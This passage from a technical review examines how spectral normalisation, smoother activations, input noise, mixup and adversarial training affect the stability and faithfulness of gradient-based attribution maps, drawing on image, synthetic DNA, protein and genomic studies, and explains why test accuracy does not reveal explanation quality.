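An activation function contributes more curvature if earlier layers stretch its input. If they stretch it by a factor of 3, a bend that spans 0.3 in the activation's input spans only 0.1 in the network's input. Limiting the slopes therefore helps limit curvature, but only if the activation functions have limited curvature themselves. A ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, so the curvature bound for a ReLU network is infinite, however small the spectral norms are.

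### Experiments with low-curvature networks

Srinivas and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a smoother function,

s(x) = (1/β) log((1 + exp(βx))/2)

For large β this activation is close to a ReLU, and as β goes to 0 it approaches the straight line x/2. Each layer learns its own β, and a penalty keeps β small. Their low-curvature network combines it with spectral normalisation and limited batch normalisation. They also trained networks with only one of the three changes.

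The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The gradients and curvatures are those of the loss, averaged over test images.

| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% |
| Spectral normalisation only | 23.9 | 359 | 77.6% |
| Limited batch normalisation only | 20.9 | 66 | 77.3% |
| Smoother activation only | 17.0 | 57 | 77.3% |
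| All three | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% |
| All three and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% |

Spectral normalisation alone didn't lower the curvature. Curvature appeared to rise, but this may be chance, since the standard network's figure varied by 75 between runs. Either of the other two changes alone reduced curvature to about a quarter, and adding spectral normalisation to them didn't reduce it further. The full combination took 60% longer to train, mostly because of spectral normalisation.

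The network with all three changes had slightly longer gradients than the standard one but much lower curvature, so a network's curvature can be lowered without shortening its gradients. When Srinivas and colleagues added random noise to the images, the gradients of low-curvature networks changed about a tenth as much, relative to their length, as those of standard networks.

Stable explanations don't guarantee robust predictions. Under an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the low-curvature network's accuracy was 39.7%, only slightly above the standard network's 37.6%. Adding a gradient penalty raised the low-curvature network's accuracy to 63.4%, close to the 64.7% achieved with adversarial training.

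Srinivas and colleagues use the gradient of the loss, so their curvature also counts changes in that gradient's length, which complicates the comparison with gradient penalties. In a linear model with two classes, the loss gradient always points in the same direction, so the rescaled map never changes. Yet the normalised curvature is p times the length of the logit gradient, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. Part of the fall from 271 to 89 under the gradient penalty may therefore reflect smaller gradients rather than steadier maps. Smaller gradients can't explain the result for the low-curvature network, because its gradients were longer than the standard network's.

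The sensitivity score that Mehrpanah and colleagues use avoids the problem because it compares only the directions of maps. On ImageNette, training a ResNet-50 with a smoother activation from the start lowered the map's sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10, while accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. For a vision transformer, sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07 and accuracy from 67% to 63%. These results support the claim that low curvature stabilises maps, but the regularisers compared did not include spectral normalisation.

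### A curvature penalty that acts on gradients

Wang and colleagues penalise curvature directly with smooth surface regularisation, which adds a term to the loss equal to the largest eigenvalue of an approximate matrix of second derivatives. The approximation uses only the predicted probabilities and the gradients of the logits, because the second derivative of a ReLU network's logits is zero almost everywhere.

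With two classes, the penalised quantity works out as

p(1 − p)‖g‖²

where g is the gradient of the difference between the two logits and p is the probability of one class. So in this case the method is a gradient penalty that is strongest where the network is least certain. It can still steady the map, because an average penalty on squared slopes also flattens ripples in the function, as described earlier for input noise. But it doesn't penalise changes in the direction of g.

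They tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20 and 500 images, using attacks that change the map while keeping the predicted class. Their measures included the angle between the maps before and after the attack, which doesn't depend on the gradient's length. The penalty made nearly all the maps more stable than ordinary training did, by nearly every measure. It did about as well as adversarial training and sometimes better. A method designed to keep integrated gradients stable did best, but it took longer to train and lowered accuracy.

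Wang and colleagues also found that attacks on one kind of map can affect another. They searched for image changes that altered an ordinary ImageNet network's saliency map, then measured how much other maps changed. The saliency map scored 0.93, integrated gradients 0.80 and SmoothGrad 0.48, with higher scores meaning a larger change in direction. Switching from saliency maps to integrated gradients therefore offers little protection if the network itself is highly curved.

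### 1-Lipschitz networks with an optimal-transport loss

The most favourable results for explanations come from Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. They changed the loss as well as the layers. For two classes with labels y of 1 and −1, their loss is

average of f over class −1 − average of f over class 1 + λ × average of max(0, m − y·f(x))

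The first two terms push the outputs for the two classes as far apart as the Lipschitz limit allows. This is one form of the optimal-transport problem, the problem of moving one class's distribution onto the other's over the least total distance. The last term penalises examples that the network misclassifies or classifies correctly by less than a margin m.

Serrurier and colleagues prove that the gradient of the best such f at x points along the line between x and its partner in the other class under the transport plan. If the classes are far enough apart, following the gradient for a distance of |f(x)| leads exactly to the decision boundary. The map therefore shows which pixels to change, and in what proportion, to turn the image into a member of the other class.

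In the two-input example, the optimal transport plan moves (1, 0) to (−1, 0). Among linear models with a norm of at most 1, the one with weights (1, 0) has the lowest loss. The constraint always binds, because more slope on x1 would always lower the loss. This leaves no slope for x2, whereas hard normalisation left some when it had to fit labels of 0.5 and −0.5.

Serrurier and colleagues compared their networks with ordinary ones of similar size on four image datasets. In the table, fidelity is the correlation between the attribution of a group of pixels and the drop in the output after replacing those pixels with noise. Instability is 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps of nearby inputs. All the figures are for saliency maps, and the ordinary network's figure comes first. The figures for CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, are for the label "Mustache".

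| Dataset | Fidelity (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.001 → 0.156 | 0.91 → 0.59 |
| CelebA | 0.052 → 0.244 | 0.77 → 0.51 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.080 → 0.091 | 0.69 → 0.58 |
| ImageNet | 0.004 → 0.240 | 0.74 → 0.60 |

Neither score depends on the overall size of the gradient, so a change in size alone can't explain the improvement. But an instability of 0.60 means a rank correlation of only 0.40 between the maps of nearby images. Not every method improved, either. On ImageNet, the fidelity of Grad-CAM fell from 0.046 to 0.029.

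The networks' accuracy on photographs fell from 98% to 96% for cats and dogs and from 75% to 67% for ImageNet. With twice as many parameters, ImageNet accuracy was 70%. Training took three to six times as long.

Serrurier and colleagues also report that their saliency maps are almost the same as SmoothGrad maps, so averaging over noisy copies of the input is unnecessary. Their fidelity scores on ImageNet are inconsistent with this, at 0.240 for the saliency map and 0.001 for SmoothGrad. They based the claim on the Euclidean distance between the two maps, which can be small simply because both maps have small values.

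On ImageNet, the saliency maps of 1-Lipschitz networks matched the parts of images that people had marked as important more closely than the maps of any of over 100 other networks, including one explicitly trained to match people. This is strong evidence that the maps are legible, though not that they are faithful.

None of this isolates the effect of spectral normalisation. Serrurier and colleagues used orthogonalised layers, which constrain every singular value. Their networks also had no batch normalisation and used a different activation function and loss from the ordinary networks. Any of these changes could have contributed to the stability. The Lipschitz limit alone can't explain it, because their activation function sorts pairs of values and so computes max(x1, x2), whose map flipped in the example above.

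### Spectral norms and attention maps

A spectral norm affects the stability of attention maps more directly. These maps are easier to attack when attention can concentrate on one patch. A transformer computes scores from a query matrix and a key matrix, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite a bound by Zhai and colleagues, under which attention can become more concentrated as the spectral norm of the product of these two matrices grows.

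With two image patches, for example, the attention weights depend only on the difference between the patches' scores. If the scores can't differ by more than 1, each weight stays between 0.27 and 0.73 whatever the attacker does. If they can differ by 5, an attack could move a weight from 0.01 to 0.99. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that higher learning rates increased this spectral norm, which is why those rates made attention maps less stable.

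Limiting the norm should therefore make attention maps steadier but also prevent the network from focusing on a single patch. They replaced softmax instead, so this remains a prediction. The synthetic DNA task in the next section tests the penalty on ordinary weight matrices more directly.

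## The regularisers compared on one task with known answers

The experiments described so far used different networks, data and scores, so their results can't be used to rank the regularisers. Majdandzic and colleagues tested batch normalisation, input noise, mixup, manifold mixup, adversarial training and a spectral-norm penalty on the same synthetic DNA, where the planted motifs show which letters a map should mark. Input noise did well, as the theory predicts, but adversarial training did worst. The first layer's activation function, which isn't a regulariser, made more difference than most of the regularisers.

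### The task and the networks

The dataset has 20,000 sequences of 200 letters: 14,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing. Outside the motifs, all four letters are equally likely. Each positive sequence contains at least three motifs drawn from a core set of five, with repeats allowed (the maximum per sequence is five in the main text and six in the appendix). The motifs in negative sequences come from a pool that includes 50 motifs outside the core set.

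All the networks had four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The first layer used either a ReLU or an exponential activation, which turns a filter's output u into eᵘ. Half of the designs without adversarial training had batch normalisation before each activation. Majdandzic and colleagues trained each network for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the weights that did best on the validation set. By default, the networks used 10% dropout after each convolutional layer and 50% after the fully connected one. The "standard" networks below are therefore already regularised and lack only the extra method.

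| Method | Setting |
|---|---|
| Input noise | Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 |
| Manifold noise | Gaussian noise added at a randomly chosen layer, which can be the input |
| Mixup and manifold mixup | α = 1, so every blending weight is equally likely |
| Adversarial training | ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, with 15 attack steps of 0.005 |
| Spectral-norm penalty | λ = 0.01 |

Including standard training, there were seven methods. Combining each with two activations, with and without batch normalisation, would give 28 configurations, but no adversarially trained networks used batch normalisation, which leaves 26. Training each configuration from 15 random initialisations produced 390 networks.

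Majdandzic and colleagues then discarded every network with an AUROC below 0.97. AUROC is the probability that a network scores a random positive sequence higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network can pass this filter without using all the core motifs. Suppose it recognises four of the five perfectly, ignores the fifth and ranks sequences by how many motifs it finds. If both classes contain three to five motifs per sequence and the negative sequences draw theirs from all 55, its AUROC is about 0.99. Recognising only three of the five gives about 0.96, which is too low to pass. A faithful map for the four-motif network would leave about a fifth of the planted letters blank, and its signal-to-noise ratio would be about a fifth lower. This is small compared with the differences between configurations, which reach a factor of six.

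### The results

The attribution signal-to-noise ratio compares the average score at the planted positions with the ten highest scores elsewhere, so a map of pure noise has a ratio well below 1. For example, if the scores are the absolute values of normally distributed noise and 150 of the 200 letters are background, the ratio is about 0.36.

The table gives averages over the networks that passed the filter. The ratios are for saliency maps, but Majdandzic and colleagues report that integrated gradients and SmoothGrad lead to similar conclusions.

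| Training | Batch norm. | Exponential: ratio | AUROC | Networks | ReLU: ratio | AUROC | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 1.721 | 0.976 | 15 | 0.783 | 0.974 | 12 |
| Standard | yes | 2.445 | 0.974 | 9 | 1.481 | 0.981 | 4 |
| Input noise | no | 2.490 | 0.980 | 13 | 0.943 | 0.982 | 14 |
| Input noise | yes | 2.979 | 0.981 | 15 | 0.884 | 0.977 | 15 |
| Manifold noise | no | 2.001 | 0.976 | 15 | 0.834 | 0.976 | 12 |
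| Manifold noise | yes | 2.785 | 0.976 | 12 | 1.097 | 0.982 | 5 |
| Mixup | no | 1.932 | 0.976 | 15 | 0.749 | 0.975 | 15 |
| Mixup | yes | 2.458 | 0.976 | 12 | 1.568 | 0.980 | 3 |
| Manifold mixup | no | 1.511 | 0.977 | 15 | 0.595 | 0.977 | 14 |
| Manifold mixup | yes | 2.057 | 0.982 | 14 | 0.555 | 0.975 | 12 |
| Spectral-norm penalty | no | 1.782 | 0.983 | 13 | 1.570 | 0.983 | 15 |
| Spectral-norm penalty | yes | 2.039 | 0.978 | 11 | 1.358 | 0.976 | 8 |
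| Adversarial | no | 1.148 | 0.977 | 15 | 0.471 | 0.973 | 14 |

Mean AUROC ranges only from 0.973 to 0.983, while the ratio ranges from 0.471 to 2.979. Networks with input noise, batch normalisation and an exponential first layer have the highest ratio, and adversarially trained ReLU networks have the lowest. The lowest ratio is not far above the 0.36 of the noise example.

Multiplying the whole map by a constant doesn't change the ratio, so a regulariser can't raise or lower it just by shrinking all the gradients by the same factor. Such shrinking complicated some of the comparisons in earlier sections. The table gives only averages, though, so it is hard to say how many of the smaller differences are due to chance.

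### The first layer's activation

Exponential networks had a higher ratio than ReLU networks in all 13 pairs. The ratio averaged 2.10 for exponential networks and 0.99 for ReLU networks across the configurations. Without batch normalisation, switching from ReLU to the exponential multiplied the ratio by 2.2 to 2.6 for every training method except the spectral-norm penalty, where the factor was 1.1.

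The slopes of the two functions may explain why. A first-layer filter slides along the DNA and computes how well each stretch matches its pattern. Suppose the match is 4 at a real motif and 1 at a stretch of background that resembles part of the motif by chance. A ReLU has a slope of 1 at both, so it gives them equal weight in the gradient, and the later layers have to distinguish them. The slope of eᵘ is eᵘ, which is 54.6 at the motif and 2.7 at the background. The exponential therefore gives the motif about 20 times as much weight in the gradient, apart from any effect of the later layers.

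In *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, Koo and Ploenzke (2021) had already found that an exponential first layer consistently leads filters to learn recognisable motifs. They reasoned that later layers can't easily correct background noise once the exponential has amplified it, so the network has to suppress that noise in the first layer. Other activation functions gave similar benefits when they were reshaped to resemble an exponential over the range of typical inputs.

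How much the exponential helps also depends on the rest of the network. Ghotra, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Interpretable Convolution-Based Hybrid Networks for Genomics*, tried it on a similar task in networks that combine convolutions with attention and other layers from language processing. After the first layer, a pooling step keeps only each filter's highest output in each window, and they varied the window size. The exponential greatly improved the saliency maps when the windows were small, but helped only slightly when they were 24 positions wide.

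Ghotra and colleagues explain that small windows preserve the order of a motif's parts, so later layers can assemble the whole motif from fragments. Large windows lose that order, so the first-layer filters have to learn complete motifs whichever activation they use. The exponential is therefore most useful when the network could otherwise spread a motif over several layers. Their signal-to-noise ratio divides by the 20 highest background scores instead of the ten highest, so its values aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

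This makes the table harder to use for ranking regularisers. An exponential network with standard training had a ratio of 1.721, higher than any ReLU network's, with or without regularisation. For this kind of data, changing one activation function would make the maps clearer than most of the training methods would.

### Batch normalisation and the networks that failed

With an exponential first layer, batch normalisation raised the ratio in all six pairs, by 14% to 42%. If batch normalisation had no effect, all six would rise by chance one time in 64.

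The two-input example pointed the other way, because there the normaliser preserved the large initial weight on the useless input. But that model had no exponential, and batch normalisation can help an exponential directly. If û is a filter's standardised output, the activation is

exp(γû + β) = exp(β) × exp(û)^γ

so the learned scale γ acts as a power. If the standardised matches are 4 and 1, the slopes differ by a factor of 20 when γ is 1 and by a factor of about 400 when γ is 2. Adjusting one number per filter is enough to increase the contrast between motifs and background. Without the normaliser, the network has to scale up all of the filter's weights to get the same effect. This could explain the consistent rise, although Majdandzic and colleagues didn't test it.

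With ReLU, the ratio rose in the three pairs where few of the 15 batch-normalised networks passed the filter: standard training (4), manifold noise (5) and mixup (3). It fell in the three pairs where more passed: input noise (15), manifold mixup (12) and the spectral-norm penalty (8).

Given this pattern, selection may have caused the rises. With standard training, the comparison is between the 4 most accurate batch-normalised networks and the 12 most accurate plain ones. If more accurate networks in a configuration also tend to have clearer maps, the stricter selection inflates the batch-normalised average. An average ratio of about 0.53 among the 11 rejected batch-normalised networks would be enough to bring the mean for all 15 down to 0.783, the plain networks' figure.

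Majdandzic and colleagues found no correlation between test performance and the ratio among the networks that passed, which makes a strong bias less likely. But pooling all the configurations could hide a correlation within one of them. The rejected networks may also have been quite different from those that passed. In the three groups where few networks passed, the mean AUROC of those that did was 0.980 to 0.982, compared with 0.975 to 0.977 in the other three. If most of the rejected networks had narrowly missed the cutoff, those that passed would probably be just above 0.970. Training may instead have either clearly failed or produced a particularly good network.

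A researcher who trains many networks and interprets only the accurate ones will see ratios like those in the table. But averages over the three to five networks selected out of 15 are weak evidence of what batch normalisation does to a typical ReLU network. Reporting the ratio for all 390 networks, or comparing the three most accurate networks in each configuration, would help to show this.

The counts may contain an error. They add up to 317, but according to the text, 327 networks passed. One of the three smallest counts (3, 4 and 5) could be missing a leading 1, which would account for the difference of exactly 10. This is only a guess, and it would still leave the other two groups very small.

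### Input noise, mixup and manifold mixup

Input noise raised the ratio from 1.721 to 2.490 in exponential networks without batch normalisation and from 2.445 to 2.979 in those with it. In ReLU networks without batch normalisation, it raised the ratio from 0.783 to 0.943. Accuracy also rose slightly in all three cases. In ReLU networks with batch normalisation, the ratio fell from 1.481 to 0.884, but that comparison is between all 15 networks with noise and the 4 surviving standard ones.

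This fits the earlier analysis, in which noise penalises slopes in every direction, including directions in which the data don't vary. In the first three comparisons, manifold noise had effects of the same sign, but smaller. It adds noise to the input only when the input is the randomly chosen layer, so it penalises the network's input gradient less often.

Mixup hardly changed the ratio. The largest difference from standard training was a rise from 1.721 to 1.932, and in plain ReLU networks the ratio fell slightly. Mixup trains the network only on inputs in the plane of valid encodings, although Majdandzic and colleagues, in their paper on correcting gradients, suggest mixup and manifold mixup as ways to control how a network behaves away from valid DNA.

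Manifold mixup doesn't either. When it blends hidden activations, they come from a first layer applied to real sequences. If a filter's four weights at some position all increase by 0.1, its output increases by 0.1 for every real or blended sequence, just as if its bias had increased by 0.1. The two changes produce the same loss but different input gradients. The same paper also mentions the option of using the gradient correction itself as a regulariser during training, which would act directly on the off-data slope.

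Manifold mixup lowered the ratio in all four comparisons with standard training. The drop was about 12% to 24% in the three comparisons that don't involve the small group of batch-normalised ReLU networks. Manifold mixup doesn't always harm explanations of DNA networks, though. *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* found that it could achieve high accuracy and interpretability, similar to well-tuned conventional regularisers.

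The choice of α could account for the difference. With α = 1, the smaller share is at least 25% in half of the blends, so the networks train on many sequences in which two sets of motifs overlap at similar strength. A smaller α would produce milder blends. Majdandzic and colleagues tried only one setting of each regulariser, so their table ranks only those settings, and a different α, noise level or attack budget could reverse some of the results.

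### The spectral-norm penalty

In ReLU networks without batch normalisation, the spectral-norm penalty doubled the ratio, from 0.783 to 1.570. No other regulariser improved these networks nearly as much. All 15 networks trained with the penalty passed the filter, so selection can't have inflated their average. They also shared the highest mean AUROC in the table, 0.983.

In the ReLU networks with batch normalisation, the ratio fell from 1.481 in the 4 standard networks to 1.358 in the 8 penalised ones. A small effect isn't surprising, because a normaliser can cancel the penalty, but so few networks are poor evidence of a fall.

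The penalty hardly helped exponential networks, possibly because the exponential had already suppressed much of the background that the penalty would otherwise remove. The ratio rose from 1.721 to 1.782 without batch normalisation and fell from 2.445 to 2.039 with it.

Smaller weights also reduce the exponential's contrast. If the penalty halves a filter's match scores, from 4 and 1 to 2 and 0.5, the slope at the motif falls from 20 times the slope at the background to 4.5 times. In a ReLU network, halving the scores leaves both slopes at 1. In an exponential network, the penalty may therefore remove spurious weights and weaken the contrast at the same time. The weaker contrast doesn't explain the fall with batch normalisation, because the normaliser can restore the scores to their former size.

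The theory behind the penalty also fits ReLU networks better than exponential ones. The product of the layers' spectral norms limits a network's slope only if no activation function has a slope above 1, and the slope of eᵘ has no upper limit. Majdandzic and colleagues point out that an exponential network is still approximately linear near any one input, but the slope there depends on the filters' outputs as well as the weights.

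### The poor result for adversarial training

Adversarial training lowered the ratio from 1.721 to 1.148 in exponential networks and from 0.783 to 0.471 in ReLU networks. Nearly all the networks passed the filter, so selection can't explain the drops. Without results for batch normalisation, we can't tell whether adversarial training would also have done badly in the configurations that suited other methods best.

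Koo, Qian and colleagues (2019) had reported the opposite in *Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics*. They too used synthetic genomic data, and found that deeper networks generalised better but gave less interpretable attribution maps. Regularisation, random noise in the data and adversarial training all improved interpretability significantly, especially with smaller datasets.

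An experiment on protein sequences favoured adversarial training even more clearly. In *Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful*, Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues created sequences of 40 amino acids. In the positive class, a run of at least six amino acids of a particular type determined the label. Every sequence also contained a distractor, a similar run unrelated to the label. They trained networks to perfect test accuracy and checked that removing the distractor didn't change the predictions.

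Their score, precision, is the share of a map's k top-ranked positions that belong to the signal, where k is the signal's length. A random ranking would score about 0.15 for a signal of six amino acids. The table gives the range of scores across three such tasks for their convolutional network.

| Training | Precision, input gradient | Precision, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 0.41–0.45 | 0.83–0.86 |
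| Dropout | 0.32–0.39 | 0.81–0.89 |
| Weight decay | 0.45–0.52 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Input noise | 0.79–0.82 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Adebayo and colleagues report results for noise and adversarial training at two strengths each, but the two adversarial rows are identical in every cell and the two noise rows differ in only one. Separate runs are unlikely to match this closely, so the table provides little evidence about how much the strength matters. The difference between adversarial training and no regularisation is still very large.

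The attack budget of 0.05 in the DNA experiment doesn't look extreme. A mutation changes one of a letter's four numbers from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, while the attack moves each number by at most 0.05. If the gradient at a position is (3, −1, −1, −1), mutating the preferred letter lowers the output by 4, and the attack lowers it by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, or 7.5% as much. So the attack can weaken a motif but not erase it. The protein budgets went up to 0.09, and Adebayo and colleagues report that even 0.01 worked. A budget that suits one task may still be wrong for another, especially since they chose the strongest setting that kept test accuracy perfect.

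The way DNA is encoded could limit the benefit of training against ℓ∞ attacks, because this training may leave an off-data component in the gradients, as the theory of these attacks predicts. But the encoding can't by itself explain why the two DNA studies disagree, because Koo and colleagues also worked with DNA sequences.

**The amount of data** could explain a smaller benefit from adversarial training, but not the drop of a third or more in the DNA experiment. Koo and colleagues saw the largest improvements with small datasets, and the DNA experiment used 14,000 training sequences.

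The signal-to-noise ratio penalises maps that concentrate on a few letters of each motif, and adversarial training tends to make maps sparser. Suppose 40 planted letters each score 1 and the ten highest background letters each score 0.5, so the ratio of their averages is 2. If training raises 10 of the planted letters to 2 and lowers the other 30 to 0.2, the planted average falls to 0.65 and the ratio to 1.3, although the ten top-ranked letters are still all planted ones.

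Sparsity could therefore explain part of the drop, but not all of the conflict with the protein results. If every planted letter outranked every background letter, as a precision close to 1 implies, the ratio would be above 1. The adversarially trained ReLU networks had an average ratio of 0.471, so background letters must have outranked planted ones in many of their maps.

Majdandzic and colleagues trained on ordinary sequences for 5 epochs, on both ordinary and attacked sequences up to epoch 20, and on attacked sequences alone after that. They kept the weights from the epoch with the best validation performance. If the validation sequences were unattacked, that epoch could have come before most of the adversarial training, so some of the "adversarial" networks might be ordinary networks that stopped training early. Adebayo and colleagues instead trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked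 sequences.

The task may also matter. In the protein sequences, one run of amino acids determines the label, and a network can learn it perfectly. In the DNA task, a network has to combine evidence from several motifs, and random background contains many partial matches. An attack can strengthen all of these matches at once, and the network's response might increase their attribution.

The schedule and the task seem more likely explanations than the encoding or the amount of data, but no experiment has distinguished between them. One could train the DNA networks with several budgets, save them at fixed epochs and compute both scores on the same maps. This would show whether adversarial training failed on this task or only under these settings.

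## Why test accuracy does not reveal the quality of explanations

Test accuracy measures how often a network's predictions match the labels on a finite set of inputs. It does not measure how the output would change if one of those inputs changed slightly, which is what an input gradient describes. Two networks can therefore agree on every test example and still have very different gradient maps.

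Inputs that can only be 0 or 1, as in the DNA encoding, give an extreme example. Take

f(x) = x₁ + x₂  and  g(x) = x₁ + x₂ + 6x₁(1 − x₁)x₂

The extra term in g is zero whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, so the two functions agree on all four valid inputs and score the same on any test set. At (1, 1), the gradient of f is (1, 1) and the gradient of g is (−5, 1). Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) give (1, 1) for f but (0, 2) for g, because the path runs through invalid inputs. Changing either input from 1 to 0 at (1, 1) lowers both functions by 1. An explainer that only swaps in valid values, such as one that replaces each DNA letter in turn, would produce the same map for both functions.

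Equally accurate networks can also rely on different features if each set of features is enough to predict the label. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites two examples from gene activity data. Bontonou and colleagues got similar accuracy on tumour data from classifiers with substantially different top-ranked genes. Crawford and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser and regulariser changed the selected genes without a matching change in performance. In such cases, the explanations can differ and all be faithful.

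Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford (2022) point out in *seqgra* that laboratory methods have systematic biases, which appear in both the training and the test data. Learning these biases raises a model's test accuracy but adds nothing to the understanding of biology, so they often prefer a simpler model that predicts less well.

### Benign overfitting

In benign overfitting, a flexible model fits even the noise in its training labels and still predicts new data well. Majdandzic and colleagues suggest this is one reason accurate networks can have unreliable attribution maps. Bartlett and colleagues analysed it in linear regression, where a small example can show how it works.

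Suppose each of 100 training examples has one useful input, x₁, which is 1 or −1, and 10,000 junk inputs, which are randomly 0.01 or −0.01. The label is x₁ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Many sets of weights fit all 100 labels exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. This set has a weight of about 0.99 on x₁ and fits the noise with junk weights of about 0.05 each.

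On a new example, the junk contributions mostly cancel and shift the output by only about 0.05, so the model always gets the sign of x₁ right. But the absolute values of the junk weights add up to about 400, which leaves x₁ with 0.25% of the gradient map. A model that ignored the junk would classify equally well, and its gradient map would be entirely on x₁. Training with input noise of 0.15 would shrink the junk weights by about two thirds and the weight on x₁ by only 2%.

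The junk inputs are almost off-data directions, since the gradient describes the effect of changing them by 1 and they never move by more than 0.02. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* that deep networks are trained for accuracy rather than smoothness, so noise or benign overfitting can leave the function rough around the data and its gradient maps unstable. This is consistent with Bordt and colleagues' finding that gradients became less aligned with the data as networks fitted their labels more closely. However, Majdandzic and colleagues don't separate benign overfitting from other causes of noisy maps.

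### When accuracy is informative

Test accuracy is a better guide to the quality of explanations when models differ greatly in how well they predict. A network that barely predicts the label has missed most of the relevant features, so even a faithful explanation of it reveals little about the task. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) credits this argument to Breiman and to Yarkoni and Westfall. Its own claim applies only to a class of statistical models with correct causal assumptions, and it notes textbook cases in which wrong causal assumptions improve predictions but distort the estimated effects.

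Krismer and colleagues give an example where the more accurate network also had the better explanations. They trained two networks to recognise where a pair of proteins, SOX2 and POU5F1, bind to DNA. One was fully connected. The other had filters 11 letters long, enough to cover both motifs, and ignored where in the sequence a match occurred. The second network was much more accurate on both simulated and experimental data. Its integrated gradients fell almost entirely on the motifs, while the fully connected network's did not.

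They also trained six versions of a small network on simulated DNA, with and without batch normalisation and dropout. Networks with batch normalisation needed up to 100,000 more training examples to reach nearly perfect performance. The version with dropout after every hidden layer was best both at predicting the label and at basing its predictions on the planted positions. With enough data, all six versions approached a perfect score, so accuracy could no longer be used to rank them.

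Accuracy also becomes informative if the test inputs vary in the directions that the map depends on. Suppose x₂ in the two-input example is randomly 1 or −1 at test time, while the label still depends only on x₁. The batch-normalised model, x₁ + 5x₂, drops to 50% accuracy. The plain model, x₁ + 0.5x₂, still classifies every example correctly, although its mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.25.

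Genomic test sets seldom provide this kind of variation. Nagai and colleagues note that researchers usually hold out random sequences or whole chromosomes, which can closely resemble the training data. Experiments that measure the effects of deliberate changes to DNA are a stricter test, because researchers often read an attribution map as a prediction of those effects. Even these experiments use only valid DNA, so they can't reveal the model's slopes in directions away from valid DNA, which the gradient correction described earlier removes.

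### How training settings affect predictions and explanations

In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) asked whether training settings that change a network's explanations change its predictions to a similar extent. For each of four image datasets, they used 30,000 small convolutional networks that other researchers had trained with randomly chosen settings. The settings included the optimiser, learning rate, activation function, dropout and an L2 penalty on the weights. The architecture and random seed stayed the same.

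For a given image, Karimi and colleagues compared the predictions of networks with different settings, and then compared their attribution maps. They measured the difference between two predictions or two maps, a and b, as

2 − 2 exp(−γ‖a − b‖²)

where γ sets the scale. This is 0 for identical results and approaches 2 for very different ones. They then correlated the effects on predictions with the effects on maps. As a reference, they used an "explanation" that simply copied the prediction, for which the correlation is 1.

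Karimi and colleagues made these comparisons within groups of similarly accurate networks. For input gradients and integrated gradients, the correlation was higher in the more accurate groups but remained moderate. They also shuffled the predictions and recomputed the maps to estimate how much of a setting's effect on the map passed through the prediction. This estimate fell further short of the reference as the networks became more accurate. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the effect did not pass through the prediction.

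A low correlation doesn't prove that the maps are bad. If two networks make the same prediction for different reasons, their maps should differ, and the reference explanation would miss this. But the result shows that similar predictions don't guarantee similar maps. This finding may not extend to modern networks, because the networks tested had only 4,970 parameters and the best CIFAR-10 group was 50–57% accurate. It also doesn't isolate the effect of any one regulariser.

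Networks trained with the same regularisers and other settings can still differ. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training data or the random choices made by dropout. On CIFAR-10, the networks' accuracy was about 86%, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points. When two networks gave the same prediction for an input, the researchers measured how many top-ranked features the two shared.

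Networks with similar accuracy may rely on different features. In experiments on tabular data, varying the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between these features most, while on images the source of randomness mattered less. If only one network is trained with each regulariser, a difference between the networks could therefore be due to their random seeds.

### One network, several explanations

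The quality of an explanation depends on the method that computes it as well as on the network. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. They measured three things:

- **Recall** is the share of planted variants that a method ranks in its top 1%. They planted 400 artificial variants with known links to height. These included dominant ones, where one copy has the full effect, and recessive ones, which need two copies.
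- **Precision** is 1 minus the ratio of decoys to real variants among the top-ranked ones. If a method picks 80 real variants and 20 decoys, about 20 of the real ones are probably there by chance too, so precision is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75.
- **Relative spread** is the standard deviation of a variant's score across ten separately trained networks, divided by its mean. Lower values mean more stable explanations.

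| Method | Recall, all variants | Recall, dominant | Recall, recessive | Precision | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Saliency with SmoothGrad | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

All the recall figures come from the same trained network, so differences in accuracy can't explain why they vary. Saliency found 99% of the dominant variants, which means the network must have responded to them. The 39% recall of integrated gradients is therefore a failure of the explanation method.

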